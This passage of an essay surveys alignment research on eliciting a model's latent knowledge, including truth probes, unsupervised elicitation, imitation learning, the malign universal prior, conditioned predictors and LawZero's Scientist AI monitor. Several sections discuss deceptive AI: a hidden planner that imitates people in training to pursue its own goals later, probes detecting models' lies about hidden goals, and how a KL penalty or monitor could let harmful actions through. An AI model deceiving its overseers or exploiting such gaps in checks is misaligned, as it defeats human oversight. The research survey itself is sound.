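The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. A method that examined the model's internal workings might be able to distinguish the two. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and share names for them, so the theorem does not address the part of the original problem about how to translate a concept that people lack.

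*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to get around the evaluator's limits by training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling the model how good the oversight is, and asking it in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator it has never encountered, and the feedback can't guarantee that.

### Looking for truth inside the model

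Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the answers in a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. They gave the model yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and entered each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted the average activations for each answer, to remove the trivial difference between the two words. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. Its training used no correct answers. For each question it minimised

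[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²,

where *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two versions. The term in square brackets is zero when they add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the other term penalises hedging. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and zero when either of them is 0.

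The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still contained the right answers when its output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the result depends largely on one model, because the prompt did not mislead most of the others at all.

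The probe also doesn't show which of its two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the more accurate interpretation, though they describe a method that in principle doesn't need them.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that nothing in the formula is specific to truth. For any property *h* that is 1 for some of the questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, which is the best possible score. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe.

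In practice, the probes found whichever feature was most prominent. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the final word. In a less artificial test, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice stated her opinion several times and emphatically.

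A probe that tracks Alice's opinion is uncomfortably close to a human simulator, even though it was trained without any human feedback. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

### Letting the model write the labels

Some researchers keep the human labels but hope that the model will do better than the people who wrote them. This is called weak-to-strong generalization, and Burns and others at OpenAI tested it in 2023 with a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, with an added training term that rewarded confident predictions. The resulting model came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, which was much better than the small model but short of GPT-4's full ability.

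Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the weak labels as well. Their method starts by labelling a few examples at random, typically eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It gives a set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = α·*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P*(*D*) measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. It is higher when the labels all follow from one concept. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as when the labels mark two different answers to the same sum as correct, and it keeps the search from labelling everything "true". The weight α sets the balance between the two. The search keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

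The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake, and one of them reproduced the findings separately with different code. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3 models.

| Task | Probe from Burns and colleagues | Method of Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
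| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog task is the most relevant to Christiano's question, because people scored only 60% on it. Pretraining had given the model an ability that people mostly lack, and the method brought it out without any labels. The researchers could still check the results because the bloggers had stated their gender.

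Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so any errors in its scores affect the comparison.

The method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model chose the poem that person would prefer no more often than chance. This limit matters for concepts like "good" or "what Hugh wants", because a pretrained model probably has a prominent concept of what people generally call helpful, but Hugh's own wishes may be more like the preference for sun poems. Wen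 and colleagues accept that people would still have to choose the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why maximising *P*(*D*) helps, even though labels can agree with each other and all be wrong. A few correct labels fit a huge number of rules, so a learner that only fits those labels may settle on a bad one. The pretrained model can narrow the choice because it assigns some combinations of answers far higher probability than others. On this account, the search uses no labels, but the whole training process is semi-supervised. Christiano counted semi-supervised learning as feedback learning.

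### The 2026 stress tests

Later results suggest that Christiano's caution still applies to questions people can't check. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments used unusually convenient data, in which truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer the model could give. They tested a range of methods on data without these advantages, and none was reliable. Some used no labels, while others trained a probe on labels from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what it learned would carry over.

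As in the experiments with Alice, irrelevant features easily disrupted the methods. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website more by political leaning than by truth, even though the prompt included a question about which were factually correct. These models had received only pretraining, and asking for a concept in plain words was not enough to get it.

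The methods struggled more with rare dangers. Canavan and colleagues trained them on sequences of computer commands that were either all safe or 99% safe, then tested how often they ranked a random new safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about maths. Combining several probes, or mixing the two kinds of training, helped only in some cases.

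These experiments don't directly refute Wen and colleagues. Canavan and colleagues used a prompting method instead of fine-tuning models on the models' own labels. The method takes less compute, and earlier work had found it about as accurate. They also didn't test weak-to-strong generalization, and their models were much less capable than the best of 2026.

Probes do better when researchers have relevant labels. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labeled for statements that the model had reason to believe were false. The probes then detected lies about hidden goals that nobody could have identified from the text alone. The researchers could confirm that these were lies because they knew which goals the models had been given.

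Without such knowledge, a failure may go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Nobody could test the method on real cases beforehand, because the correct answers would be unknown. A probe that had learned to output what people believe would match its users' answers on everything they could check.

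## Systems built mainly from a predictor

An approval-directed agent uses its predictor to rate actions. An imitation learner is simpler, because it leaves out the ratings and does what it predicts its user would do. Christiano calls this a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital. The user produces training data by operating the machine by remote control, so the user's outputs have the same format as the machine's. A user who is bad at the task can get help from another AI system, and the copycat then learns to imitate the pair.

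Imitation is attractive because it offers a simple safety rule, that the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do. It won't try to take over the world unless the user would. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) pointed out that imitation was also already familiar, since image classifiers copy human labellers and translation programs copy human translators. Christiano worried less that such systems would become dangerous than that they would stop working and developers would replace them.

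### Stacking blocks

Christiano's main objection is that a machine usually can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy may be useless. Suppose a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

If the robot stacks with probability *q* and fails otherwise, the two do the same thing only when both fail. The probability of this is

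0.05 × (1 − *q*),

which is highest, at 5%, when *q* is 0 and the robot fails every time.

A more standard measure, KL divergence, gives the same answer. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. From the robot's behaviour *R* to the person's behaviour *H*, it is the sum over all outcomes *x* of

*R*(*x*) ln[*R*(*x*) / *H*(*x*)].

The person never takes 10 seconds, so *H* is 0 for that outcome, and the divergence is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The best imitator by this measure never stacks the blocks, although its designer would much prefer that it stack them slowly.

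Predictive training normally minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the person to the machine, but this doesn't help in the example. That divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person does something the robot can't. Even if the robot could manage a 3-second stack once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence would be about 6.36 if it failed the rest of the time and 6.48 if it stacked slowly in 90% of attempts, so slow stacking would still score worse than failing. A defender of imitation could argue that a learner trained this way picks up whatever human behaviour it is able to learn. That argument works better for a machine that only writes text, since it can type anything a person can, though it may still be unable to work out what an expert would type.

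In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggests that the person make the task easier to copy. Hugh always completes the task, but tries to do it the way Arthur would. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced each result. With the blocks, Eva would soon notice that only Hugh stacks in 3 seconds. Hugh would then slow down to 10 seconds, which Arthur could match.

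The resulting system can do only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection can't move at all. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a video game in which only the human can collect a certain star, so Eva learns that anyone who collects it is human. A machine that keeps trying for the star may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Hugh has to notice Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, which would be harder if the rule were more complicated. The scheme does follow the advice in the unsupervised-learning post, since nobody has to find a human concept inside Arthur.

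### Goal-seeking inside a predictor

All of this assumes that an accurate predictor is harmless, which may not be true. A program has to find good moves to predict a strong chess player's move, and it has to find a fix to predict how an engineer will fix a bug. This is consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing steps for their expected results. A predictor with limited computing power may also need such reasoning to choose which computations to run. So a design that needs only a predictor may not make the problem any easier. Even if nobody deliberately builds in this reasoning, training may produce it in a form that nobody understands.

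Christiano attributed this argument to Yudkowsky and thought it mostly right, but he rejected the conclusions MIRI drew for research. Yudkowsky wanted an agent to start with the right way of making decisions, because it might keep whatever it started with. Christiano thought an agent that deferred to people could start with mistaken methods and correct them later. He still wanted researchers to begin with existing techniques.

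Planning inside a predictor isn't necessarily dangerous, either. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had that control, so a system that took control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation. This argument is less reassuring if the imitator has opportunities that no human has ever had, because its training data has no examples of what a person would do with them.

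Cohen and Hutter also reply to the worry about planning. To imitate someone trying to manufacture computers, a routine inside the predictor might plan which emails to send and which payments to make. But the plan is only a set of numbers in memory, and nothing in the predictor carries it out. Another routine might direct the predictor's attention. To do this well, it only needs to model how its choices affect the computation it is part of. A model of their effects on the outside world would be more complicated and no more useful, so training is unlikely to produce one.

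The hardest case is a hidden planner that imitates people well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. A network containing such a planner must also have a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner only passes on that part's answer. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace the planner with something simpler or more useful, though they admit that this is not a "knockdown argument". Their argument covers only systems trained to imitate, so it doesn't extend to the reinforcement learning that developers now add.

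### The universal prior

In 2016 Christiano described a stranger way for a predictor to go wrong. It concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The score of a string *x* is

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over all programs *p* that print *x*.

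To predict the next bit, one compares the scores of *x* followed by 0 and *x* followed by 1. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a very short program has a high weight even if it takes trillions of years to run.

Some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. He estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read off the output. The inhabitants might realise that someone in another universe could be using the universal prior to make decisions. They could simulate that person's world and make their own program output the data the person sees, so that it predicts correctly and keeps its weight. At an important moment, they could switch to a false prediction that serves their goals.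 The program doesn't need extra instructions for this, which would make it longer, because the inhabitants devise the plan themselves.

An honest program could predict the same data by simulating the person's own universe and reading the data from the right place in it, but specifying that place takes many bits. The inhabitants can save some of those bits by considering only places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. Xu guesses that they would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in 1,000. Together these would save 30 to 40 bits, while a 16-byte universe takes 128 bits to specify. Xu considers 128 bits small because he guesses that the circumstances of such a decision take about a million bytes to describe. But the weights depend on the difference in length between the two programs, and on his more cautious figures,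 simulating the inhabitants' universe adds more bits than it saves.

Cohen and Hutter object to the same step. The inhabitants have to pick this person's data from all the important situations they might exploit, and they are unlikely to pick correctly. Cohen and Hutter think a program that chose from the same range of situations directly, with no inhabitants, would be simpler. It would also have no reason to lie. Christiano had argued that describing this range directly would usually take more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out. The dispute depends largely on which description is shorter, and neither side has a calculation that settles it.

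Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take more seriously the worry that the universal prior is malign. The prior doesn't account for the predictor being part of the world. A predictor using it would give a low probability to running inside a robot, and if it were put in one, it might favor strange explanations of what it observed. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. To make it malign, the inhabitants of another universe would need that universe to be simple, and they would need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes.

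Nobody can compute the universal prior. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* extends the problem to neural networks large enough to simulate the Game of Life. But a language model does far too little computation for each word to simulate the history of a civilisation, so the argument has little direct bearing on present systems. It does show that a perfect record of past predictions can't by itself rule out a harmful prediction later.

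### An oracle trained only to predict

A predictor might be safer if people used it only to answer questions. In 2019, one researcher proposed training an advanced system entirely by self-supervised learning. Developers would hide parts of a fixed collection of text or video and train the model to fill them in. They would then build an interface to the finished model and ask it, for instance, how people would most likely have cured Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI.

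The safety argument is that after each mistake, gradient descent only changes the model so that it would have predicted that item better. It doesn't reward the model for making the next item easier to predict, so the model has no incentive to manipulate people into producing predictable data. Christiano later became less confident in this argument and lost enthusiasm for the approach. Once people act on a model's answers, some predictions can become self-fulfilling, and training on a fixed dataset doesn't teach the model to handle that.

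The proposal also relies on the model learning human concepts and how words relate to the world, and on designers finding a way to use that knowledge. This is close to what the post advised researchers not to count on.

### Asking what a camera would record

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what a predictor can safely do if nobody solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They start from an example in the report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in which a model predicts what a camera will show, even if the footage is misleading. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events lead to text on the internet, which developers then collect and filter. They also thank Christiano for useful conversations.

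The user supplies some text as if the camera had recorded it, and the model predicts what else the camera would have recorded. For example, the user might describe a researcher starting a project, then ask for the results a year later, and the model would have to predict the work in between. The user can specify only observations, so a prompt can include a newspaper report of a discovery but can't guarantee that the discovery happened in the world the model predicts.

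The model may also explain an observation in an unexpected way. If its data show that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. With the added information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

The most serious risk is that the model will predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malicious one. Suppose, for illustration, the model estimates that machines will write 1% of future research papers, but that a machine's paper is 1,000 times as likely as a human's to solve a certain hard problem. If a user asks for a paper that solves the problem, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the model will imitate a machine. Hubinger and colleagues would word the request so that the model predicts human writing instead, but this is likely to get harder as users ask for more impressive results.

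This approach avoids having to find a human concept inside the model, but it requires the model to be a predictor of the world, even for observations unlike any in its training data. The model must also choose each prediction only for its accuracy, not to make later predictions easier. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics or an agent seeking power. They write that if they knew only that a model had been trained to predict, they could do nothing safely with it. They are hopeful that the model will be a predictor because prediction is such a simple objective, but that is still a stronger assumption about the inside of the model than Christiano wanted researchers to make.

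They count some kinds of fine-tuning as conditioning too, including reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original predictor, measured by the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail as a safeguard when the original model is a Bayesian predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that is unsure what a person would do has to give some probability to many actions. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for always taking that action is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however much harm the action does. A large enough reward would outweigh that penalty.

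### Scientist AI

The most ambitious current design is Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to develop it as an alternative to the leading companies' models. The system was still under construction in November 2026.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people teaches it to choose answers for their effects, which can give it goals nobody intended. LawZero therefore never trains the Predictor, the central component of its system, to act or hold a conversation.

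*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a formal argument for the design. The Predictor learns from statements in ordinary language that carry information about their standing, so that it can distinguish a fact from something that somebody wrote. Its training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which for a statement *s* and data *D* is

*P*(*s* | *D*) = the sum over hypotheses *h* of *P*(*s* | *h*) × *P*(*h* | *D*).

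Each hypothesis assigns *s* a probability and is weighted in proportion to its credibility given the data. According to the paper, a Predictor trained this way can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself, and the constraints that make it accurate also make coordinated deception harder.

Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a plan for the system to monitor other AI models and block them where necessary. Averaging over hypotheses could make such a monitor cautious. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and predicts that an action is harmless, while another has a weight of 0.1 and predicts that it will certainly do harm. The Predictor would estimate a 10% chance of harm, and a monitor with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that considered only the most likely hypothesis would allow it.

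The design needs a model that can assign a sensible probability to any sentence. Christiano treated such a model as the easiest of his three cases when he described approval-directed agents, and his later post warned against relying on anything like it. Developers can score the Predictor on statements that somebody has checked. For a statement that nobody can check, such as whether a complicated plan would harm people, the Predictor has to extend the human meaning of "harm" correctly. A hypothesis that works like the human simulator may fit all the checked examples just as well as the right interpretation. Averaging over hypotheses helps as long as the right interpretation keeps a reasonable share of the weight, but if its share fell to 1 in 10,000, the monitor in the example could let the action through. No practical system can sum over every hypothesis, so the real Predictor will only approximate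 the posterior.

The formal argument covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that people could still use the Predictor as part of an agent. A short program could ask it how likely each available action would be to achieve some goal, then take the action with the highest probability.
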